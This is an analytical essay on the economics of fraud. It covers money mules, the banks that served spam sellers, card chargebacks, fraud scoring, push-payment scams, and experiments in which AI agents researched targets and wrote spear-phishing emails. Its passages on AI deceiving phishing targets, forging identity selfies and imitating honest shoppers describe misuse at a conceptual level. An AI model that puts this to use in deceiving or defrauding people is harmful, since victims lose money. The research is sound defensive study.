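Suppose a gang has 1,000 logins and 20 mules, each of whom can handle two transfers. It can carry out 40 thefts, and 960 logins go unused. With 10,000 logins it could pick the richest accounts, but it could still carry out only 40 thefts. If better security cut its supply to 100 logins, it could still carry out 40. Another 20 mules would double its income.

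Fraud detection can give spare logins some value. Suppose banks block 70% of the gang's transfers. If each blocked transfer also exposes the mule's account, the gang's 40 attempts produce only 12 thefts. But if the account stays usable, the gang can try again with another login. It would then need about 133 logins to complete its 40 thefts, and any beyond that would add nothing.

Florêncio and Herley give evidence that stolen logins were plentiful and mules scarce. Researchers who watched a single botnet, Torpig, for ten days found 8,310 stolen bank logins, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, said that most received only one transfer, so using all those logins would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every transfer the available mules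 could handle.

Stolen logins were also cheap. Sellers on underground markets asked for no more than about 5% of the money in an account, and often far less. One batch of logins to accounts holding $10 million was on offer for $500. If emptying the accounts were easy, the sellers would have done it themselves.

The low prices are weaker evidence than they look. They are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no study that had observed a completed sale. In earlier work, the two had also argued that prices are low because so many sellers cheat that buyers won't pay much even for a genuine login.

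Phishers' choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while less than 1% of attacks targeted the four largest American investment firms combined. One of those firms, Fidelity, held roughly a hundred times as much money as passed through PayPal. Fidelity's login was no stronger than PayPal's, and PayPal offered customers an extra security code. But PayPal was built for sending money to strangers, while Fidelity's customers seldom moved money out. Phishers may also have favored PayPal partly because a mass email probably reaches more PayPal customers than Fidelity customers.

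According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs argued that small and medium-sized businesses, rather than mules, are the real victims, because they have to bear such losses themselves. Florêncio and Herley had acknowledged that Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. They calculated that if thieves took $10,000 a year from each of 1% of the 1.25 million American businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees, the total would be $125 million. Krebs's objection affects who pays for the theft, but thieves who break into a company's account need mules too.

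### The banks behind spam

Spammers who advertised pills, imitation watches and pirated software faced a similar bottleneck. Their customers paid willingly by card, and the spammers could send almost unlimited messages, but they needed a bank that would collect the payments.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced those banks by buying the goods (*Click Trajectories*, 2011). They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, grouped the shops by the organisation behind them, and tried to place 120 orders. They paid for each with a different prepaid card, and the card issuer showed them which bank had collected the money. The 76 orders that went through involved only 13 banks. Three banks served more than 95% of the trade when the researchers weighted each shop by how much spam advertised it.

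Those banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A new web address cost under a dollar, and hosting could cost as little as $30 a month, but the researchers found nobody who would provide a new merchant account in less than five days. Banks are careful about such accounts because they have to cover refunds to cardholders, called chargebacks, if the merchant disappears. Virus Bulletin warned in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam sold nothing directly.

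Brand owners and card networks soon put the idea into practice. Brand owners bought counterfeit goods, card networks traced the payments, and the sellers' banks had to act or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the results over two years with 429 successful test orders from 40 sales organisations, which used 30 banks between them. Accounts named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days.

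Across the whole sample, complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks, but the figures give little evidence that complaints put more of them out of business. After an account named in a complaint went out of use, the researchers' next successful purchase from that seller went through a different bank in 69% of cases, and in 21% they never made another successful purchase. Sellers also stopped using accounts that nobody had complained about, and in 18% of those cases the researchers never made another successful purchase either.

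Pirated software was the exception. Purchases stopped for good after 6 of the 16 accounts named in complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 others. These numbers are small, but the sellers' statements support them. One large software maker had pursued every seller and every new account, and sellers began announcing that they were closing. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's term for pirated software. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that company's products while still selling pirated copies of other companies' software.

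Other sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Some online pharmacies demanded identity documents from new customers, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Alternatives to cards, including Bitcoin, helped little. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment companies that had built systems to reject suspected test purchases and shared blacklists of buyers.

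AI could improve that screening, and it already makes spam cheaper to write. It could also cheaply place test orders for brand owners. But a seller who loses an account still has to find another bank willing to take the risk.

### Could AI supply the mules?

The gang in the example would gain almost nothing by using AI agents to steal more logins. To raise its income much, it would need the agents to find more mules, get more transfers out of each mule, or get more transfers past the banks.

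Recruiting mules mostly takes conversation, which language models do well. One criminal could conduct thousands of job interviews at once, in many languages, and use an AI agent to track how much each mule can safely receive. But each mule still needs a bank account and is useful for only a transfer or two, so the criminal has to keep finding new people.

Recent British figures leave it unclear whether mule cases are rising. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier, with people under 30 accounting for 57% of them. Cifas runs a national fraud database, so its figures depend on what its members detect and how they label it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and a new category for reporting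 mules. Cifas also counted over 22,000 mule cases in the whole of 2025. If it counted them the same way, about 14,000 fell in the second half of that year, and the number did not rise in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months.

These figures do not show how many mules AI recruited. *All the Pieces Matter!* found that hardly any of the discussion of AI on the dark-web fraud forum it studied was about getting the money out. Anecdotal evidence from firms gave Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments made through Britain's open banking system, the impression that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

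Mules may also be less scarce than they were in 2010. According to UK Finance, British banks disrupted 12,438 of them in 2025, yet criminals still received more than 519,000 payments from customers they had deceived, each of which needed an account to receive it. Losses from stolen logins still fell that year, which suggests that banks' checks on outgoing payments now prevent much of the theft that Florêncio and Herley thought the shortage of mules prevented.

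### Accounts in false names

A thief who can open accounts under false names doesn't need mules, who charge a commission and might keep the money. Banks soon freeze such accounts, so the thief needs a steady supply. Florêncio and Herley calculated that if each account survived five transfers, a thief would need 200 accounts to use all 1,000 stolen logins in the example.

Opening an account at an American bank used to require visiting a branch, usually on camera, with a government document and a Social Security number. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas to open accounts with fake passports.

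Many banks now open accounts through an app and ask for pictures of an identity document and the customer's face instead of a branch visit, but AI can forge both. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud protection, warn that criminals use deepfakes and "selfie injections", which replace the phone camera's image with a fabricated one. The foreword gives no figures for how often this happens.

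Cifas recorded over 63,000 identity fraud cases involving bank accounts in 2025, up 10%. Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025* reports a 455% rise for personal instant-access and easy-access accounts. Launderers would want such accounts, but the figures don't show how many moved stolen money or how many involved AI. Meanwhile, UK Finance reports that the number of card accounts criminals opened with stolen or fake documents fell 13% to 21,141, so forged identities have not overwhelmed every kind of check.

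There is strong evidence that a thief needs an account at a bank or a similar firm, but weaker evidence that the account needs a real person behind it, and most of that dates from when customers had to appear in a branch. If AI makes forged faces and documents good enough, the supply of accounts will depend on how well banks check new customers and how closely they watch new accounts. American banks, for example, may delay access to money paid into an account less than 30 days old.

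### Instant payments and cryptocurrency

A bank can recall a payment only while the money is still somewhere a bank can reach. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* cites an analysis by RUSI, a British research institute, which found that more than half of the money entering mule accounts leaves within an hour. Most of it goes through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system. An AI agent that controlled the accounts could move the money on in seconds, so a fraud team that needs an hour to react would be too late.

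Speed helps the thief much less against checks a bank makes before releasing a payment. British banks stopped 70% of attempted theft from online, phone and app banking in 2025, up from 65% the year before, although instant payments were already in wide use. A fast transfer to another British account also leaves the money in the banking system, so somebody still has to withdraw it in cash, send it abroad or buy something the bank cannot take back.

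A thief can use the stolen login to buy cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. The seller then takes over the mule's role, accepting a payment that a bank may reverse and handing over something that nobody can take back. An exchange that did this freely would lose money for the same reason as a bank that refunded irreversible payments. Exchanges therefore have reasons beyond the law to check customers' identities and delay suspicious purchases, though forged identities would weaken those checks too. Stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency, spare the thief from price swings, but the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze them.

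The fall in losses from stolen access to British bank accounts suggests that money from a hacked account hasn't become easy to convert, at least in Britain. Criminals can move large sums through cryptocurrency. Among the laundering cases reported in the year to November 2025, the accountancy firm BDO lists a single British one worth £4.8 billion, about 46 times the year's losses from stolen account access. But that case isn't evidence that money from hacked accounts has become easy to convert.

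Laundering marketplaces could also ease the shortage of mules. Florêncio and Herley pointed out that criminals cannot enforce contracts, so a thief who has logins but no mules takes a risk by dealing with a stranger who has mules. A marketplace that held the payment until the launderer delivered would reduce that risk, and AI agents could do the bargaining. Gangs could then rent one another's idle mules. They would use the existing mule accounts more, but banks would still freeze each account after a transfer or two.

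All these obstacles matter only if the attacker wants to keep the money. Florêncio and Herley suggested that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for profit was good news, because getting away with money is much harder than causing damage. An attacker who only wanted to cause chaos would not need mules, and could use the 960 logins that the gang had to leave idle. The bank could still reverse most of the transfers, since nobody would be moving the money out of its reach. But it might have to do so for many customers at once, while they waited to use their accounts.

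## How card payments absorb fraud

A thief can buy goods directly with a stolen card number, whereas a stolen bank login is hard to turn into money. Many online shops will ship to anyone who enters the card number, expiry date and a short code, all of which are usually printed on the card. The owner gives these same details to every website they shop at, so the details are hard to keep secret.

Even so, fraud takes only a small share of card spending. Fraudsters stole €1.3 billion in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). That was 0.033% of spending, or 3.3 cents in every €100, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). People are willing to use such a weak system largely because somebody else usually pays for the fraud.

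### One disputed purchase

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order running shoes for $100 from an online shop that paid $90 for them. The shop sends the card details to its bank, which forwards them through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. That bank sees an open account with enough credit and approves the payment, so the shop ships the shoes.

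Three weeks later, the cardholder notices the charge and reports it. The issuing bank refunds the $100 and claims it back from the merchant's bank, a reversal called a chargeback. The merchant's bank then takes the $100 from the merchant, plus a fee of $15 in this example. The table shows how much each party has gained or lost after each step, excluding the ordinary fees for accepting cards.

| | Cardholder | Issuing bank | Merchant's bank | Merchant |
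|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop ships the shoes | −$100 | $0 | $0 | +$10 |
| The issuing bank refunds the cardholder | $0 | −$100 | $0 | +$10 |
| The issuing bank claims the money back | $0 | $0 | −$100 | +$10 |
| The merchant's bank collects from the merchant | $0 | $0 | +$15 | −$105 |

The merchant can contest the chargeback, but proof of delivery is little help if the parcel went to the thief. If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank bears the $100 loss. The card network writes the rules and usually bears none of the loss.

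In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie calls this sequence a waterfall and says the loss nearly always ends up with the merchant. He puts the worldwide cost of such fraud at $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Hardly any of these cases reach court, because the process is mostly automatic and suing would be far too expensive. In *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie imagines a merchant spending 18 months and $100,000 in legal fees over an $80 order.

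According to Moore and Anderson's *Economics and Internet Security* (2011), American card-issuing banks normally paid for fraud in physical shops, while merchants often paid for fraud online and by phone.

### What the cardholder can lose

American law limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. If the thief used only the card number, online or by phone, the cardholder owes nothing. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* explains that a number alone gives the merchant no way to identify the person using it. A bank must investigate the claim before charging the cardholder, but it can refund the money without investigating.

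Debit-card holders have to act faster. Regulation E, which also covers stolen bank logins, limits their liability to $50 only if they report a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft. If they take longer, the limit is $500 (Benton 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). In one of Benton's examples, a customer who learns of the theft on Monday but reports it on Friday, after the thief has taken $700, can owe $500. Customers who don't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can lose everything the thief takes between that deadline and the report.

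These limits apply even if the customer was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card. The card networks usually go further than the law and promise that customers will pay nothing, with some exceptions. All these rules cover payments that the customer did not authorise, and a customer who is tricked into sending money has much weaker protection.

### When banks could blame their customers

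Refund rules also affect how carefully banks protect their systems. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes the best-known evidence, which comes from cash machines in the 1980s and early 1990s. After an American court believed a customer over her bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault. They told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

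A bank clerk once issued an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank did not believe her. It identified the clerk only because he confessed.

According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, American banks spent less on security than British banks but suffered much less fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, and the banks became careless. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that the low American spending puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested that the explanation was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became lazy, according to Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security*.

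Under generous refund rules, some customers made false claims, but Anderson cites an estimate that these cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the countries differed in more than their refund rules. Anderson relied on interviews, court papers and customers' statements, and was advising people who were suing British banks. But his cases show how carelessness led to losses. At one bank, a manager scrapped several controls on cards and PINs to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet for fear of harming their careers.

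The same problem could make AI-driven fraud worse. Complaints are often the first sign of a new kind of fraud, and a bank that assumes its customers are lying will miss that sign.

### Chips, PINs and a second check

Criminals can easily copy the magnetic stripe on an old payment card, but a chip is much harder to copy. Chips work only if shops buy terminals that can read them, and American shops had little reason to do that while banks paid for counterfeit card fraud. In October 2015, the card networks therefore began assigning the loss from certain types of fraud to whichever party used the less secure technology, as the Atlanta Fed's *Learn the ABCs of the EMVs with This Q&A and FAQ* (2015) explains. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop swiped a counterfeit copy of its stripe, the shop bore the loss.

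The change helped banks more clearly than it reduced fraud. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, studied in-person debit-card payments. Some networks approve and settle a payment with a single message, while others use two. On the single-message networks, counterfeit fraud rose from 3.2 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.4 cents in 2017, then fell to 1.7 cents in 2021 (Kansas City Fed, 2025). On the two-message networks, counterfeit fraud did not fall, and total in-person fraud rose. Banks' loss rates on those networks still fell, while those of merchants and cardholders rose.

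In Britain, chips and PINs reduced fraud in shops, but Moore and Anderson report that criminals switched to online purchases and to foreign cash machines, where copied cards still worked. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found that online fraud rose gradually over ten years, without the immediate jump seen in Britain. Hayashi suggests that fraudsters had less reason to move online while they could still use counterfeit cards in shops.

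European law tackles online fraud by requiring *strong customer authentication*, which means the customer must confirm a payment with two different kinds of proof, such as a fingerprint and a particular phone. Banks may skip this for some payments, including small contactless ones and online ones they judge low-risk, but they are then liable for any fraud.

In 2024, card payments within the EEA that skipped strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those that used it. Many exemptions are meant for safer payments, so if strong authentication did nothing, we would expect the payments that skipped it to have a lower fraud rate. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not be compulsory, the fraud rate was about seventeen times that of domestic payments. Foreign payments differ in other ways, so the lack of strong authentication probably explains only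 part of that gap.

### Who bears the losses now

The European card fraud rate fell slightly in 2024, but cardholders still bore 38% of the losses. Cardholders in Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia often bore more than 70%, while in Ireland banks bore more than 80%. The EBA and ECB suggest that customers may bear a high share of fraud losses partly because some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in the banks' favour. A customer who appears to have confirmed a payment may find it harder to deny having made it, so a check that prevents fraud can leave the remaining victims worse off.

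The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) has the latest American figures for debit cards. According to RegAlert's summary, the average fraud loss was 17.6 cents per $100, about five times the European rate for all cards. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of cards and banks.

The table takes the merchants' shares from PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs* and the latest bank shares from the Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*. The last row is the remainder, which presumably fell on cardholders.

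| Share of US debit-card fraud losses | 2011 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 46.9% | 49.9% |
| Banks | 59.8% | 33.4% | 28.3% |
| Remainder | 1.9% | 19.7% | 21.8% |

The customers' remaining share of more than a fifth is surprising, because the networks promise that customers will usually pay nothing. Late reports and rejected claims may explain some of it. Merchants and banks can also recover part of their share from customers through higher prices and fees, so even a cardholder who gets a full refund helps pay for fraud.

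### Why a shop accepts some fraud

Merchants could prevent nearly all of this fraud if they were willing to lose enough customers. McKenzie gives the example of a shop that insists on a firm handshake before every sale, which would shut out foreign fraud gangs along with most of the shop's customers. Online shops face milder versions of the same choice. Asking for a billing address helps catch thieves, but each extra field on the order form drives away some honest buyers.

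McKenzie argues that a company's head of fraud should no more aim for zero fraud than its head of marketing should aim to spend nothing on marketing. The best amount of fraud is what remains when preventing any more would cost more than it saves.

The running shoes show how to find that point. A genuine order earns the shop $10. A fraudulent one costs $90 in goods and a $15 fee, or $105 altogether. If p is the chance that an order is fraudulent, the shop's expected profit from accepting it is

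(1 − p) × $10 − p × $105

This is positive as long as p is below 10/115, or 8.7%. Suppose the shop receives 100 orders that each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent. On average it earns $950 from the 95 honest ones and loses $525 on the other five, so accepting them all earns a net $425. Refusing them all would prevent five frauds but earn nothing.

A company whose $100 computer game costs it $5 a copy can take much greater risks. It earns $95 from a genuine sale and loses $20 on a fraudulent one, so by the same calculation it should accept any order with less than an 83% chance of fraud. In practice it has to be stricter, because card networks penalise merchants whose customers dispute too many payments. McKenzie observes the same pattern among real businesses, with sellers of games and streaming services tolerating far more fraud than sellers of phones and consoles, which have lower margins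 and are easy to resell.

The amount of fraud that is best for the merchant may not be best for everyone. The formula leaves out the time a cardholder spends disputing the charge and the further crimes the thief may fund with the proceeds. McKenzie accepts that regulation has a role where companies can "spend other people's risk budgets", as with identity theft. His argument doesn't show that the current amount of fraud is the best, or that fraud would remain affordable if it became much easier to commit.

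### Scoring an order while the customer waits

To use an 8.7% limit, the shop has to estimate the chance of fraud for each order. Fraud-scoring software does this by comparing the order with past ones. It may consider the price, the delivery address, the age of the customer's account, the device, and how often someone has recently tried the same card. The issuing bank makes its own estimate from different information, such as where the cardholder normally shops and how much they spend. Both scores have to be ready within a second or two, while the customer waits.

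Besides accepting or refusing an order, the shop can run a further check, such as phoning the customer. If a call costs $3, exposes every thief and puts off no honest buyers, it is worth making when the chance of fraud is between 2.9% and 70%. Below that range, the shop does better to accept the order without calling, and above it, the shop should refuse.

The software is trained on past orders whose outcome the shop knows, but the shop learns those outcomes late. An order counts as fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it. Cardholders usually do this weeks after the purchase, and network rules typically give them about four months. The shop never finds out whether the customers it refused were honest. If a genuine customer falsely disputes a payment, the software then rates similar customers as riskier.

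In Europe in 2024, fraud came to 8 or 9 cents per €100 on online card payments that skipped strong authentication because a risk analysis had rated them safe. The rate for all card payments was 3.3 cents, but that includes contactless payments in shops, where fraud is rare.

### Ten times as many attempts

Suppose the shop receives 100,000 honest orders and 1,000 fraudulent ones a month. The honest orders bring in $1 million in profit before fraud. The shop's software stops 90% of the fraudulent orders, and the other 100 cost it $10,500, or about 1% of that profit.

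If AI agents help criminals place 10,000 fraudulent orders and the software still stops 90%, then 1,000 get through and the shop loses $105,000, more than a tenth of its profit. To bring the loss back to $10,500, the software would have to stop 99%.

A rise in fraud attempts also changes which orders the shop should accept. For example, 1 in 100 orders from new customers who want fast delivery might once have been fraudulent. If the number of fraudulent orders rises from one to ten while the 99 honest orders stay the same, the chance of fraud becomes 10/109, or 9.2%. That is above the shop's 8.7% limit, so it should now refuse these orders or check them further.

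Disputes take weeks to arrive, so the shop may ship 1,000 stolen pairs before it recognises the new pattern. An attacker's speed matters most to a merchant during this delay. A person placing each order by hand would do less damage in the same time.

### Which checks AI could get past

The assumption behind the tenfold rise is that AI makes fraudulent orders easier to place but no harder to recognise. AI could also make them harder to recognise, though it will help with some kinds of fraud more than others.

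Most of the card numbers criminals hold often don't work, so they test them in bulk. Ordinary software has done this for years, and AI agents add little useful speed. The issuing bank and the network see the attempts on a card at every merchant, so they can block a number or slow down a sudden wave of failures. Agents that behaved like ordinary shoppers and spread their attempts across thousands of merchants would be harder for any one merchant to notice, but the networks would still see the whole pattern. The criminal would also still have to turn each working card into goods or money.

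Imitating honest customers is a more serious threat. Fraud scoring works only as long as thieves look different from genuine buyers. An AI agent can browse at a human pace, write a plausible message to customer service and place an order of an ordinary size. Signs of automated shopping will also become weaker evidence of fraud as honest customers use AI agents to shop.

Evidence that takes time or money to acquire is harder to imitate. An agent cannot give a new account ten years of purchases, and a thief who orders shoes needs an address where somebody can collect them. But a thief can take over an old account, which McKenzie warns is more dangerous than opening a new one, because a business may hardly question a large order from a customer of ten years.

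Further checks could also become less useful. McKenzie says phone numbers and voice calls disrupt large-scale fraud because they cost more than invented identities. AI makes the calls cheap, but it doesn't make the numbers cheap. In the earlier example, a perfect $3 call was worth making when an order's chance of fraud was between 2.9% and 70%. If AI voices deceive the shop half the time, the call is worth making only between 5.7% and 11.2%. The shop should therefore refuse an order with a 20% chance of fraud, even though four out of five such customers are honest.

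Many shops refund a damaged item on the evidence of a photo and don't ask for the item back. Suppose the refund for a pair of shoes is $100, and taking the pair back and inspecting it costs $8 and catches every false claim. Waiving the return saves $8 on each claim but loses $100 on each false one, so it makes sense only if fewer than 8% of claims are false. Image generators can produce a picture of a torn shoe for almost nothing, which could push the share of false claims above 8%.

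When a customer sends a picture to support a refund claim for shoes, the shop can ask for the shoes back, which defeats a fake picture however realistic it is. Honest customers also have to mail their shoes back. Sellers of restaurant meals can't ask for returns, so they have to rely more on each customer's record. A customer with one account cannot make hundreds of claims without attracting attention, so large-scale refund fraud also requires many believable accounts.

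A customer can buy something, receive it and then deny having made the purchase, all without forging evidence. Under US credit-card rules, a bank may not reject a claim just because the customer refuses to file a police report or sign a sworn statement. If the merchant is going to pay anyway, the bank has little reason to look closely. AI can write a more convincing complaint, but bad writing was never much of an obstacle. This kind of fraud is limited because customers have to make claims under their own names, and a bank can close the account of someone who makes too many.

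AI could still increase false disputes by making them effortless to file. An assistant that offered to dispute any unfamiliar charge would produce mistaken disputes as well as dishonest ones, and each would cost the shop in the example a $15 fee. AI could also help the merchant contest disputes by gathering the delivery record and the customer's messages within seconds. At the moment, it may not be worth paying someone to do that for a $20 dispute.

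Fraud detection could benefit similarly. A bank that uses AI to ask customers about doubtful payments and understand their replies could learn within minutes that a payment was fraudulent, instead of weeks later from a dispute. Banks and networks also see far more payments than any criminal does. A criminal can test which payments get through, but each test also gives the bank information.

Few of these protections depend on fear of arrest. McKenzie points out that private companies stop, judge and even punish most fraud, often by refusing to deal with the person again. Some of the protections, however, depend on the attacker wanting to keep the goods. An attacker who only wanted to hurt a shop could send stolen shoes to random addresses, and the shop would still lose $105 on each pair.

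### How much fraud merchants and banks could bear

In 2023, American debit-card fraud came to 17.6 cents per $100, of which merchants lost about 9 cents and banks about 5. If fraud rose tenfold and they split it the same way, merchants would lose about 88 cents per $100 and banks about 50.

Banks earn a fee on each payment, which averaged 73 cents per $100 in 2023, based on RegAlert's totals of $34.12 billion in fees on $4.7 trillion of payments. If fraud rose tenfold, banks' losses would take about two-thirds of the average fee, and more at the large banks whose fees the government caps. Banks' share of fraud losses has fallen since 2011, which suggests they would probably try to pass more of the loss to merchants and customers well before fraud rose that far.

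The shoe shop earns $10 per $100, so losing 88 cents of that would be unpleasant but bearable. A grocer that earns $2 per $100 would lose almost half its earnings. These figures are averages, and online merchants face a higher risk than grocers, whose customers mostly pay in person.

Card systems have survived heavy losses before. Anderson reported in 1993 that forged cards cost Italian banks almost 0.5% of the money that passed through their cash machines. That is about fifteen times the current European card fraud rate, although the Italian figure covers withdrawals rather than purchases.

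Merchants are therefore likely to turn away some kinds of orders long before they stop accepting cards. New customers, buyers with foreign cards and people who want quick delivery of expensive goods would face more checks and refusals, even if they never lost money to fraud. In Europe, banks may use the low-risk exemption only if they keep their fraud rates low, so a large enough rise in fraud would force them to ask customers to confirm more of their payments.

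## Scams in which victims send the money themselves

In an *authorised payment scam*, a criminal tricks someone into making a payment. The checks that stop a thief from using a customer's account don't detect this, because the customer logs in from their usual phone with the right password and confirms the payment if the bank asks. Refund rules for stolen cards and logins seldom help the victim, since they cover payments that the customer did not authorise.

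These authorised push payment (APP) scams cost British customers much more than break-ins to their accounts do. UK Finance figures cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) show almost half a million of these scams over Faster Payments in 2025, with losses of £461 million. Criminals who broke into accounts took £104 million that year.

### How a specialist lost $789.99

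On 26 April 2024, a PayPal user under the name Loretta Simmons requested $789.99 from Tyler Moore, who studies the economics of cybercrime at the University of Tulsa. Moore recounts the incident in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*. He shares the account with his wife, who sometimes buys vintage goods from people she meets online, so they check such requests with each other. She texted to ask whether he had seen this one. He replied with the details, mistook the exchange for confirmation and paid using PayPal's option for friends and family.

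Over dinner the next evening, they realised that neither of them had bought anything. PayPal opened a case at 8:46 p.m. and closed it at 9:04, saying it had "determined there was no unauthorized use". Its call centre had shut at nine. When Moore got through on 29 April, PayPal's staff told him to settle the matter with the seller. He explained that the seller was the scammer, and they suggested he try his bank. But the payment had cleared at four that morning, and the bank sent him back to PayPal, so he got no refund from either.

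PayPal had checked whether Moore sent the payment, which he had never denied. The payment cleared about 31 hours after his report, and he thinks the money would probably have been saved if PayPal had promptly told him to call the bank. In his view, PayPal had little incentive to do so because he bore the loss.

### What each reply costs the scammer

The Simmons scam needed only one message, but many others need days or months of conversation. Somebody has to answer each victim, remember the story and write well enough in the victim's language. This work has long limited how many people a scammer can deceive.

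It may also explain why so many scam emails that offer a share of stolen riches say they come from Nigeria. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) asked why the senders, who lie about everything else, don't name a country less notorious for scams. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* gives the answer. Sending the emails takes almost no effort, so most of the work is dealing with people who reply, many of whom become suspicious and never pay. An absurd story puts these people off before the scammer spends any time on them. Those who still reply are more likely to pay.

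The following figures are invented. Each victim who pays loses $1,000, and the costs cover all the labour spent on the people who reply.

| | Plausible story | Nigerian story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | −$10,000 | $6,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs 20 cents to handle | $9,800 | $7,980 |

When human labour costs $20 a reply, only the Nigerian story makes money. Once a reply costs less than about $2.22, the plausible story becomes the better choice. Cheap conversation would therefore let scammers talk to more people and also remove their reason to put off sceptics, who now often recognise a scam by its absurdity.

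Herley's argument models what would be profitable, and doesn't show that scammers reason this way. But there is direct evidence that large scam operations ration their labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court a victim for weeks and then recommend a fake cryptocurrency investment. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level scammers. Most of these 115 were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work.

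In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. These workers asked early on about a person's job, family and investments, and dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. Most of the work followed scripts. Once a victim trusted them, they had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who obtained the money.

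### Emails written by AI

Researchers have tested whether AI can do the persuading, most often with phishing emails. Phishers usually want a password rather than a payment, but they also have to find out about a person and write something that person will believe.

In 2023, people still wrote more effective phishing emails than GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) sent emails to 112 participants. Between 30% and 44% clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

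A year later the gap had closed, at least in a small experiment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people recruited around universities into four groups. The participants had stated their university and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails. For two of the groups, an AI agent searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual email.

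| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Each email cost about four cents. A person doing the same research and writing needed about 34 minutes per email.

With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%. The comparison with human experts is also limited, because the experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research for their whole group instead of tailoring each message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment and adds no new participants.

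A much larger study found a smaller effect. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 employees of a German university during its regular security training. Software looked up each email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message, for about three cents. These messages got 10.0% of recipients to click. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got 24.2% to click. Generic emails got about 4% to click, whether a person or an AI had written them.

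In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate by about 70% compared with generic emails sent to 600 people who had information online. On average, just under 6% of those 600 people clicked. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but most of their generic emails went to staff about whom the software had found nothing online, and those people may differ in other ways. Personalisation made little difference for the people with the most information online, because the models tended to turn long profiles into vaguer emails.

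Two features of the study probably lowered the click rates. The university had warned its staff that a test was coming, and the researchers used small models that run on an attacker's own hardware and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The university also let the emails through its spam filter, which probably raised the click rates, though perhaps only slightly, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

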